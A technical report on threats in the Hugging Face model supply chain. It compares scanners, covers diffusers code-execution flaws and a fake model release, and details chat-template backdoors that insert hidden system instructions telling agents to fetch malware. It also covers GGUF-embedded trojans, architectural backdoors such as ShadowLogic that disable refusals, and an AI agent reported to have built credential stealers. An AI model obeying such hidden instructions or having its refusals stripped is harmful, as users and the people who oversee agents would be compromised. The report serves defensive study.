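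The claim about eliminating false positives has much less evidence behind it. Testing it would require running JFrog's scanner on a large set of harmless files that other scanners flag, and also on malicious files, since a scanner that never flags anything would have no false positives. Qin and colleagues compared only open-source scanners. Digregorio and colleagues did observe JFrog's scanner on the Hub, where both it and Protect AI's flagged harmless Keras models. JFrog itself warns in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that some models marked dangerous on the Hub are harmless and that some malicious ones are not marked.

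The Hub's combined label follows the most severe verdict, so adding a more accurate scanner can only leave the label unchanged or make it more severe. Even a perfect scanner from JFrog would not have removed false alarms from it. Users benefit when they open the individual results and see that JFrog's verdict differs from the others.

### Three scanners on the same files

Qin and colleagues built PickleBench, a collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious pickle-based models, to compare scanners. It includes the 21 "unsafe" files, the 685 files without a Hub result, and models from Kellas and colleagues' PickleBall work. Qin's team checked the existing labels and removed the one model that had been labeled malicious but turned out to be benign.

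| Scanner | Coverage | False positive rate | False negative rate | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

ModelScan looks like the best of the three older tools only if the files it failed to analyse are ignored. It wrongly passed seven hostile files, and its published false negative rate implies that it analysed 83 of the 92, leaving nine without a verdict. An adopter who treated those nine as safe would have let in 16 hostile files, or 17%, about twice the published rate. PickleScan's 0% false negative rate also leaves out seven hostile files that it failed to analyse, which the researchers had packaged in unusual ways. Fickling's low false negative rate is unimpressive because the tool flagged nearly everything under its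 default settings.

An independent test at eBay found the coverage problem to be even worse. For *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) made 170 test files and grouped them into 145 families, so that renamed copies of a file would not count as separate evidence. Of these, 70 were hostile, 65 were harmless and ten were deliberately damaged files with no correct answer. ModelScan gave a verdict for only 67 of the 135 families that had a correct answer (49.6%). Those verdicts were all correct, but it failed to finish scanning 48 of the 70 hostile families.

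Running a second scanner helps with this but adds false alarms. Lan and colleagues also tested ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, which flagged all 48 of the hostile families that ModelScan left unfinished. It also flagged all 20 of the harmless families that ModelScan left unfinished, and 60 of the 65 harmless families overall (92.3%). Fickling flagged all 50 of the harmless families on which it gave a verdict. The researchers then combined the scanners and counted a file as hostile if any of them flagged it, which is essentially the Hub's rule for its combined label. This produced as many false alarms as ModelAudit alone.

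eBay's harmless files were built to be difficult. Most contained custom objects whose loading could, in principle, run code, so a cautious scanner had grounds for a warning even though nothing bad would happen. The error rates say little about ordinary models, but the test does show that a perfect score can hide a scanner that fails on half its files.

Error rates also vary widely between collections. Ohayon and colleagues found that PickleScan flagged all 648 harmless files they gathered from the Hub, but only 7.5% of the harmless files in the PickleBall collection. In the same tests, ModelScan flagged every file in both collections, malicious or harmless. That result is hard to reconcile with the 4.9% in the table, because PickleBench contains many of the same files. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as detected if ModelScan reported any issue with it, which may explain some of the gap.

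Their own scanner, SafePickle, has the same difficulty. It ignores the names of imports and learns to recognise malicious files from how often each type of pickle instruction occurs. The best version wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless files from the collection it was trained on, but 39% of harmless files from the PickleBall collection, which was not used in training. A false positive rate from someone else's test is a rough guide at best, and an adopter would learn more by running the scanner on a few hundred models the organisation already trusts.

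### How DITTO reaches a verdict

DITTO, the fourth scanner in the table, hands the file to the framework that would normally load it, such as PyTorch. The framework unpacks the file, and DITTO intercepts the load just before the pickle instructions would run. This avoids the unpacking mismatches that affect other scanners, but it relies on the framework's unpacking code to handle a possibly malicious file safely. The user may also have to specify the right loader if the file extension is misleading.

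DITTO then runs the routine instructions and records the sensitive ones without running them, along with the earlier steps each depended on. PyTorch's list of permitted items determines only what needs a closer look. An import missing from the list isn't necessarily hostile.

The full record averages about 255,000 tokens per file, which is usually too long to be useful. DITTO therefore starts from each sensitive operation, follows its dependencies backwards and discards everything else, which cuts the average to about 28,000 tokens. In one malicious file, this left two of the 258 recorded states, the import of a function that runs text as code and the call that passed it the attacker's text.

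Finally, a language model analyzes what remains. It describes how the file uses each sensitive import, assesses the intent behind that use, and classifies the file as likely benign or likely malicious. For a YOLO model, it can identify that `getattr` has a harmless purpose and that nothing accesses the network or the disk. This step takes about 96% of DITTO's running time.

Across three runs, DITTO caught all 92 hostile files every time and raised 20 false alarms, or about seven per run. In seven of the 20 cases, the language model's reasoning identified nothing malicious, but it still returned "likely malicious". In the other 13, it didn't have enough information to be sure and gave the cautious answer. The trimming improves accuracy as well as speed. Without it, false alarms rose from seven to 50 and DITTO couldn't finish analyzing eight files.

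The choice of language model matters more. The default was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors. With the older and smaller GPT-4.1-nano, it raised only three false alarms but missed 24 of the 92 hostile files (26%). Qin and colleagues explain that the missed files were demonstrations that ran a harmless command, such as printing a message, and the model seems to have passed them because they did no damage. A real attacker would use a damaging command, so 26% may overstate the danger. Still, an organisation that switched to a cheaper model without repeating the tests could go from a scanner with no known misses to one that misses a quarter of hostile files.

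Using a language model also gives attackers a new target, because the scanned file can contain text addressed to the model. In a preliminary test, the researchers hid an attack among more than 800 harmless states, along with an instruction to ignore all warnings. DITTO still flagged the attack, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt tailored to the particular model might succeed. The researchers also designed both DITTO and the benchmark, which includes attack types DITTO was built to catch, so its lead over the other scanners may be smaller on someone else's files.

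### False alarms for each real attack

About 9% of the models in PickleBench are malicious. On a typical run, DITTO raised 99 alarms, of which 92 were real. Malicious models are far rarer on the Hub, so a larger share of the same scanner's alarms will be false there.

Suppose that 1 model in 10,000 is hostile and that the scanner catches every attack. If *p* is the share of hostile models and FPR is the false positive rate, the number of false alarms for each real attack is

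FPR × (1 − *p*) / *p*

At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, this is 0.007 × 0.9999 / 0.0001, or about 70. At PickleScan's rate of 25.4%, it is about 2,540. PickleScan's rate comes from the recent files that Qin and colleagues used to study scanner failures before they assembled the full benchmark.

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, finding one hostile model takes about 12 hours with DITTO and 423 hours with PickleScan. These figures assume that 1 model in 10,000 is hostile. If 1 in 1,000 were hostile, they would be about ten times smaller. At 1 in 10,000, a scanner would need a false positive rate of 0.01%, 70 times lower than DITTO's, to raise only one false alarm per hostile model.

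Under these assumptions, a model that DITTO flags has about a 1.4% chance of being hostile, so a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack, even from a very good scanner. The alarm is still worth investigating, because that chance is about 140 times the chance for a model picked at random. How long the investigation takes may depend on the scanner's report. PickleScan and ModelScan only name the import, while DITTO also shows how the file would use it, which may save the reviewer from reading the whole file.

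### Two ways to miss an attack

Some hostile files get through because the scanner never reaches the dangerous part. The seven unusually packaged files in PickleBench are examples. Ohayon and colleagues rebuilt nine files of this type and found that existing scanners succeeded almost exclusively on plain pickle files.

Attackers have used this weakness on the Hub. ReversingLabs, a security company, found malicious models there whose pickle data was broken. PickleScan couldn't scan the files properly, but loading them could still run code.

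In other cases the scanner reads the whole file but doesn't identify what it does. Qin and colleagues made two files that hide a dangerous import by altering one of Python's own objects. ModelScan completed its analysis of both and reported nothing. PickleScan didn't identify what the files would do, and flagged them only because it didn't recognise one of the imports. Ohayon and colleagues describe a joblib file on the Hub whose name suggests it was a test. Its imports look like those of an ordinary scikit-learn model, but it runs a system command when loaded. Every Hub scanner except ClamAV had labelled it safe.

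In a failure of the first kind, the scanner often reports an error or returns no verdict, so an adopter who refuses files without a verdict is protected. That policy doesn't catch a file the scanner has misread, because the file looks exactly like a clean one.

PickleScan had flaws of both kinds in 2025. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three (CVE-2025-10155, CVE-2025-10156 and CVE-2025-10157), each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In the first two, PickleScan failed to analyse certain files that PyTorch would load without error. In the third, it compared imports incorrectly with its list of dangerous ones, so it rated some dangerous imports as only suspicious. JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025, and the maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September.

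Anyone who runs PickleScan locally therefore needs version 0.0.31 or later. Ohayon and colleagues tested version 0.0.30, so their PickleScan results predate the fixes. JFrog sells a competing scanner and has an interest in such findings, but PickleScan's maintainers accepted and fixed all three. JFrog advises organisations to remove a model if its scan fails for any reason and not to distribute it internally, which is sensible whichever scanner they use.

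### What zero misses in 92 can support

DITTO missed none of the 92 hostile files, but its true miss rate could still be above zero. If a scanner misses a share *m* of all attacks, the chance that it catches 92 independent attacks in a row is (1 − *m*)⁹². Setting this equal to 5% gives

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/92) ≈ 0.032

A scanner that misses 3.2% of attacks would still have a 1 in 20 chance of catching every attack in a test of this size, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only miss rates above about 3%. Repeating the test three times on the same files, as Qin and colleagues did, shows that the language model's answers are fairly stable but doesn't add any new attacks. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 different hostile files with no misses.

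Even the 3% is optimistic, because it holds only if the 92 files are a random sample of the attacks an adopter will face. Many of them share a method, so they provide less evidence than 92 unrelated attacks would. They also come from researchers' demonstrations and from malware that somebody has already found. An attacker who can download a scanner can keep adjusting a file until it passes, and no calculation from past samples accounts for that.

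## Code and templates published beside the weights

In November 2026, an account on the Hub published a model that had no weights. Pickle scanners had nothing to inspect and the Hub showed no warning, but loading the model with `trust_remote_code` enabled would have run a program that stole credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). A repository without a harmful weights file may therefore still contain malicious code or instructions, whether in Python code that the loader runs, a script that the publisher tells people to run, or the chat template.

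### How a configuration file leads to code

If the Transformers library doesn't include a model's class, `config.json` needs an entry called `auto_map`, which links the library's general loading classes to classes in the publisher's own Python files. The library stops with an error unless the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`, which records the user's permission but doesn't check the code. With that permission, the library downloads the Python file and imports it. Importing the file runs its statements, so hostile code can act before the library opens any weights.

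Honest publishers also need this mechanism, and not only for new language models such as DeepSeek-R1. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) gives the example of diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Such a model has several components, including one that processes the prompt and one that turns numbers into pixels, and a "pipeline" class runs them in the right order. Diffusers includes many pipelines, but a publisher who combines components in a new way may have to supply the code for a new one.

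### The diffusers flaws

Several flaws in diffusers, a library with about 7 million downloads a month, let a repository run its code even when the user had left `trust_remote_code` off, a setting users expect to prevent this. Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, published details of the flaws in July 2026.

Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. In the first, it downloaded the files, looked for custom code and stopped if it found any that the user hadn't permitted. In the second, it read the configuration again from the copy on disk, located any custom code and ran it. Only the first stage included the permission check, so an attacker could bypass it by making the second stage find code that the first had missed.

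| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | Why the check missed the code |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The two stages recognised custom code by different rules, so a file with a particular name passed the check and then ran |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The publisher could change the repository between two download requests |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The code came from a second repository, or the user loaded a local folder and skipped the download stage |

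A GitHub user called Vancir reported the three variants covered by CVE-2026-44513. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* attributes all three to the check being in the download function rather than where diffusers loaded the code.

CVE-2026-44827 was probably the most useful to an attacker. The configuration could stay unchanged and the model would still work normally, so the only visible sign was an extra Python file in the repository. Someone who read only the files named in the configuration would have missed it.

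To exploit CVE-2026-45804, an attacker had to change the repository between two requests that were about 0.3 seconds apart in local tests. The attack worked only on users who had not fixed a revision and did not already have the files. If a repository gets 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, an average of 0.035 downloads will be in that gap at any moment, so an attacker would have to change the repository about 29 times to catch one user. This makes the attack poorly suited to targeting a particular organisation, but it could work against the users of a popular model as a group. If the attacker restored the original files each time, later scans of the repository would find nothing.

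Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix, diffusers 0.38.0, on 30 April. The new version checks for permission when it loads the code, however the code got there. Anyone who updated promptly had the fix almost three months before the July publication. On older versions, repository code may run even with `trust_remote_code` off.

Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers, which affects only users who have given permission to run remote code. The library sometimes takes the configuration from one revision and the code from a newer one. It prints a warning with advice to pin the revision but runs the code anyway, so a user who has read a Python file may run a different version of it. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

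### A fake release with a script to run

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on the Hub under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script from it.

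The script started with decoy code that imitated a normal model loader. It then called a function that was named like a file integrity check but fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without showing an error.

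`trust_remote_code` offered no protection because users ran the script themselves. Safetensors weights would have made no difference either. The attackers could change the command on the text-sharing site without touching the repository, so no scan of the repository could establish what the command would be the next day. Someone who read the script could still see that it fetched and ran a command, which is reason enough to reject it.

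The repository reached first place on the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. The number of real victims is unknown. The attackers probably faked the download count, so it was not good evidence that the repository was safe.

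HiddenLayer traced some of those accounts to another publisher, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. Both versions fetched commands from the same address, but they have different hashes, so a lookup like VirusTotal's would not have connected them. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

### Credential stealers built by an AI agent

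JFrog described the model without weights in a report on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup, a new account published what looked like a tuned version of a small Llama model, but its files contained a credential stealer and no real weights. The stealer collected passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded the model and uploaded them to a Hub repository the attacker controlled. The upload would have looked like ordinary Hugging Face traffic to a network monitor.

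The stealer ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the machine that had created it. The files it sent back exposed that machine's secrets, including an API key and a database password. From these files, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. JFrog hasn't identified the person who directed the agent.

This first model had three ways to run its code, and the usual defences would have blocked two of them:

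- Two pickle files contained the stealer. PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks them.
- The chat template tried to break out of the template engine and run Python. Transformers renders templates in a sandbox that prevents this, but some servers use an ordinary Jinja engine that doesn't.
- The `auto_map` entry pointed to hostile Python files. These would run for anyone who had switched on `trust_remote_code`.

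Five hours later, the account had a new name and published the second model, this time without pickle files, so pickle scanners had nothing to detect. The model kept the one method that still works against an up-to-date installation if the user gives permission.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the stealer had reached a real victim. However, the Hub's labels would not have warned someone who loaded the second model before the takedown.

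### How a chat template adds hidden instructions

The text a chat template passes to the model may include a system message, which models learn to treat as an instruction from their operator. The chat window normally doesn't show this message.

Templates can go through the messages one by one and check what they contain, and honest templates use this for features such as tool calls. A hostile template can use the same functions to look for a trigger and add an instruction when it finds one. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, write the hostile template *T′* in terms of the original template *T*:

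*T′*(*m*) = *π* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains *τ*

*T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise

*m* is the conversation, *τ* is the trigger and *π* is the attacker's instruction, which is placed before the conversation as a system message. If the trigger is absent, the two templates produce the same text, so testing the model's answers can't reveal the difference. A reviewer can find it by reading the template, although the addition is fewer than ten lines in a program that may have hundreds.

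An attacker can download a GGUF file, replace the template and upload the result without access to the model's training or the victim's computer. Developers usually release full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed GGUF versions that most people run at home, so an unfamiliar publisher is normal.

Fogel and colleagues tested the method on 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the trigger. The trigger was a request to answer precisely, and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. With the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. In the other conditions, it changed by less than two percentage points on average.

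The effect varied a lot between models. Under attack, Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B answered 68% correctly. Among the four Llama models, accuracy fell steadily as size increased, from 19% for the smallest to 0.2% for the largest. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models better at following instructions are also better at following hostile ones, but acknowledge they haven't shown that this is the cause. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

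In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in answers. The models did so 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the answer's formatting and 67% when it was encoded. They never did so without the trigger. The attack worked about equally well in four popular programs for running models, since all of them apply the template before the model processes any input.

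Agents, which can use tools as well as write text, were vulnerable to varying degrees. In AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the altered template got Mistral-8B to carry out the attacker's task in 61% of cases, GPT-OSS-20B in 69% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. The researchers attribute the low figure partly to Qwen3-8B reaching its length limit while reasoning, not to refusals. A defence designed to separate instructions from the content of emails and web pages had no measurable effect, because the hostile instruction was already in the system message. In another benchmark, one defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36% but left the agent unable to complete any of its legitimate tasks.

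Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered models to the Hub. A screenshot of one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, shows a completed security scan with no warning. The group had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust.

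### Five hostile models among 3.27 million repositories

By November 2026, attackers were using hostile templates on the Hub. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a 26 November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories by Malspark, a security research project. The scan found five hostile GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day, and 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled them, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

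The word "victims" in Düzgün's title overstates what is known. One person can download a model several times, and Düzgün explains in the post that the number of downloads is not the number of people. KIberblick's independent German check, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

Three of the models came from the account timdedid. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction telling AI agents to download a script and run it out of sight. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

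The other two came from an account called Mir2k and combined a hostile template with a Windows trojan inside the model file. A GGUF file starts with a header and tables that describe the model, including the position and size of every tensor, and the weights follow. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts that the tables point to. Anything after the last tensor has no effect on how the model loads or answers, so an attacker can hide a complete program there. Safetensors doesn't allow this, because its loader rejects a file if the listed tensors don't fill it exactly.

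No model runner reads the part of the file that held the trojan, so the trojan could not run by itself. The template therefore contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command. A user who copied and ran this command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan could then steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam.

Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. People who downloaded a model before the change have the trojan on disk but not the instruction that leads to it. Anyone who inspected the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong.

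ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. The files contained no pickle data for the pickle scanners to examine. KIberblick reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the Hub's antivirus scan covers only files under 2 GB. Judging by its name, one of the Mir2k models has nine billion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, the model would take up 4.5 GB, so the antivirus scan would probably have skipped the file.

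The scan found five hostile repositories among the 226,310 that contain GGUF files, or about 1 in 45,000. The true number could be higher because the scan covered only certain kinds of tampering on a single day. JFrog's 13 repositories, for instance, had disappeared two days before the scan.

Taking a model off the Hub doesn't remove copies hosted elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the hostile file.

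### Code execution, a backdoor or neither

The template attacks don't fit neatly into the usual categories. If remote code execution means running the publisher's code on the adopter's machine, every chat template qualifies, including benign ones. But an ordinary template can only produce text. Llama.cpp and similar programs run it in a restricted engine with no access to files or the network.

A template that escapes its engine allows remote code execution. In 2024, the Python package llama-cpp-python had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2024-34359), which its developers fixed by running templates in a sandbox. In July 2026, an attacker similarly used a template in a dataset's configuration to run code on Hugging Face's servers, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The templates that Fogel and colleagues tested stay inside the engine and change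 only what the model reads, so a sandbox doesn't stop them.

An adopter can't judge the severity of a hostile template without knowing what the model will be allowed to do. In the timdedid attack, an agent with permission to run commands could end up running the attacker's script. The result would be remote code execution, even though the template only added a few sentences. If the same model could only display text, the attack would fail unless a person followed the instructions.

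Whether these attacks count as backdoors depends on the definition. The timdedid template hides a behaviour that appears only with a trigger, which is what machine-learning researchers usually mean by a backdoor. But it is neither a weight backdoor nor a structural one, because the model's weights and operations are unchanged, and restoring the original template removes the behaviour. The Mir2k template affects every reply, so it has no trigger and is better described as a hidden system message.

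"Template backdoor" is a reasonable name for the version with a trigger, as long as nobody assumes a test for other backdoors covers it. A scanner could correctly report no hostile pickle code, no added network and no poisoned weights in a model whose template contains instructions for agents to download malware. An adopter who receives a report of "no backdoors or remote code execution" should ask whether anyone examined the template.

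### Checking the code, the template and the file

The first step for Python is to list every script in the repository, including those the configuration doesn't mention. The diffusers flaw with the specially named file shows why. The adopter should also check the README for instructions to run something, because the fake Privacy Filter relied only on such instructions. Code that defines a model rarely needs to contact an outside server, start other programs or read stored credentials. If a file does any of these things and the publisher doesn't explain why, it makes sense to reject the model.

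Reviewing code takes skill, and a reviewer can miss something. Using the library's own version of the architecture, where one exists, is safer than reviewing repository code. If the repository code is necessary, the adopter can load the model on a machine that holds no valuable credentials and has little network access. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such machines download from the Hub but not upload to it. This would have stopped JFrog's credential stealer from delivering what it collected, though not from running.

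Templates are easier to check because they are short and the original is often public. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it line by line with another copy, so an added condition and instruction would stand out. The comparison needs an original that the adopter trusts. It also flags harmless changes, which are common because organisations often adapt templates, so a person has to read the differences.

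Reviewing templates may take less work than the number of repositories suggests. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026. An organisation could review the templates for the few model families it uses and keep a list of approved ones. A template that exactly matches one on the list would need no further review.

An automatic scanner could instead look for the typical structure of a template backdoor: a loop over the messages, a test for specific words in the user's message, and a new system instruction that depends on the result. The researchers say this would have caught both altered files in their evaluation, but a skilled attacker could disguise the pattern. The scanner would also need a broader rule to catch a template like Mir2k's, which adds its instruction without testing for a trigger.

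Some model runners accept a separate template file in place of the one inside the model. Supplying one is the most dependable remedy, because a malicious template has no effect if the program never uses it. A trojan at the end of the model file would remain, but the runner would no longer use the instruction that leads the user to it.

Extra bytes in a GGUF file show up when its length is compared with the position where the weights should end, which is the start of the data section plus the end position of the last tensor. In a hypothetical file, the data section starts at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 5,000,000,000 bytes into it, so the weights end at byte 5,006,000,000. If the file is 5,017,470,000 bytes long, it contains 11.47 million bytes that the model doesn't use, about the size of the Mir2k trojan. A surplus that large needs an explanation, since normal padding would be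 only a few bytes.

This check works even if the hidden program is new or compressed, as one of the Mir2k trojans was, because it doesn't require recognising the malware. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, runs this check, also checks the template, and can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. The tool first appeared on 27 November 2026. KIberblick hadn't tested it and advises reading its code and running it in isolation.

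## Backdoors built into a model's structure

An adopter can remove a template backdoor by restoring the original template, but a structural backdoor is harder to remove because it is part of the calculation that turns the model's input into its output. Researchers usually call it an architectural backdoor. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a backdoor in the definition of a network's architecture that, when a trigger appears, pushes the model towards behaviour the attacker has chosen.

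A backdoor built into a model's structure uses only operations that clean models also use, such as addition, multiplication and comparison. Unlike hostile code, it doesn't open files or contact servers, so a malware scanner has no dangerous function to find. A sandbox doesn't help either, because the backdoor does harm by making the model give wrong answers.

A structural backdoor is located in a model's operations rather than in its weights, the numbers learned in training. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may overwrite a backdoor stored in them, but it normally leaves the operations unchanged.

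### Computation graphs and a toy example

A computation graph is a map of a model's operations. Each node is an operation, such as multiplying the data by a table of weights, and each connection carries a result from one node to another. Training adjusts the weights that some nodes use but doesn't add or remove nodes.

Imagine a security camera whose model looks at four pixels, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white). The model calculates one score for "person" and one for "no person", and the camera reports the higher. An attacker adds a second path that starts from the same pixels:

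*d* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × (1 − *x*₃) × (1 − *x*₄)

The result is 1 if the first two pixels are white and the last two are black, and 0 for every other image. A new node at the end adds 100 × *d* to the "no person" score. Suppose that the original part of the model gives scores of 4 and 1 for both of these images:

| Pixels | *d* | "Person" | "No person" | Camera reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Person |
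| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 + 100 = 101 | No person |

Without the trigger, the extra path adds zero, so the altered model gives the same answers as the original. Retraining might change the scores from 4 and 1 to 6 and 2, but the trigger would still add 100 to the second score, and 102 is higher than 6. Training can't adjust the 100 because it is a fixed constant. If the trigger never appears in the training data, *d* is always 0, so the backdoor causes no error for training to correct.

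### From a checkerboard to any trigger

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea by giving an image classifier an extra path that reacted strongly to a small checkerboard in the corner of an image. On a standard set of images in ten classes, the altered model was 80.2% accurate without the checkerboard and 10.0% with it, which is no better than guessing. An unaltered model was 81.4% accurate without the checkerboard and 77.8% with it.

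The researchers then erased all the weights and retrained the model on photographs of celebrities. Two weight backdoors tested for comparison disappeared, but the structural one still reduced accuracy to chance. In their examples, the model identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. However, the attacker couldn't choose that answer. The method also worked only for the checkerboard and slightly reduced normal accuracy.

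Langford and colleagues removed these limits. They built logic gates, the basic true-or-false circuits of computing, out of ordinary model operations with no learned numbers. These gates can be combined to test for any pattern. They sorted the possible backdoor designs into 12 types by how the backdoor detects the trigger, how it carries the signal through the network and whether the attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives.

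All 12 backdoor types worked every time in tests, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Half needed nine or fewer extra lines of code, and 11 slowed the model by only 3.5% to 8%. Altered and unaltered models trained from the same starting point had weights that were identical to the last bit, so examining the weights could not have revealed the backdoor. These tests used a small image classifier, though, and don't show how well each type would work in a large language model.

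### ShadowLogic and later attacks

In October 2024, HiddenLayer (2024) announced ShadowLogic, a technique for adding a branch to a finished model by editing the graph in its file, without any training. In the first demonstration, a red square made an image classifier label dogs, hammers and parachutes as "tench", a kind of fish. In the second, a YOLO model stopped reporting a person whenever there was also a cup in the scene, so the attacker didn't need to edit the image. In the third, a trigger word made Microsoft's Phi-3 language model produce a fixed sentence.

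*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) uses the technique to switch off a language model's refusals. It compares the model's internal state on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts to find a direction associated with refusal, then adds a branch that counteracts that direction when the trigger appears. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama 3.2 3B, while response time increased by about 1.2%. People who have the weights can remove refusals in other ways, so this backdoor matters most to an organisation that offers the model to outsiders and relies on it to refuse harmful requests.

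More recent attacks go beyond causing a wrong label or a missing refusal. In *Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026), a structural backdoor in a Phi-4 model altered an agent's tool calls while the text shown to the user looked normal. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic et al., 2026) describes an attack on models that handle both images and text. It points out that many products reuse the same text encoder, the component that turns words into numbers, so one altered encoder could affect all those products.

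Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) is about backdoors that exploit this. These backdoors can leak or change the results of other users in the same batch, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025).

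### How well these backdoors survive fine-tuning

*Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) compares a structural and a learned backdoor in a small model that detects people. In both cases, a red square was supposed to make the model report that nobody was there.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | "No person" when the square is present |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Structural backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
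| The same, after clean fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Learned backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| The same, after clean fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Ring and Divyanshu report that fine-tuning more than halved the learned backdoor's effect, but it seems to have removed the effect completely, because the original model also missed about 36% of these people. However, the learned backdoor was crude and lowered accuracy by nine points, so a more carefully made one might last longer.

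Schulz and colleagues consider it plausible that the attack on refusals survives fine-tuning, but they did not test this. Their branch depends on a direction calculated from the original weights. If an adopter changed those weights enough, the branch would remain in the graph, but the direction might no longer correspond to refusal. A branch that overwrites the output directly, as in the toy example, doesn't have this weakness.

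### Which files contain the graph

A scanner can look for a structural backdoor only where the model's operations are.

| Format | Does the file hold the graph? | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX | Yes | The file |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes | The file |
| TorchScript | Yes | The file |
| Safetensors | No | The Python code that builds the model |
| PyTorch weights in pickle | Usually not | The Python code that builds the model |
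| GGUF | No, only settings | The program that runs the model |

SavedModel is an older TensorFlow format that lets a model run without its original code, and TorchScript is PyTorch's equivalent. HiddenLayer lists CoreML and OpenVINO as other formats that store a graph.

A graph can also contain hostile operations that aren't structural backdoors. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* warns that a SavedModel may include operations that read and write files on the user's computer. Protect AI's *PAIT-TF-301* describes a separate rule for operators that execute code when the model is in use. The name of the triggered rule therefore helps distinguish these threats from backdoors. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *DeepBeepMeep / Wan2.1* rated a repository "suspicious" in August 2026 because of suspected code execution in a TorchScript file, and listed nothing under backdoor threats.

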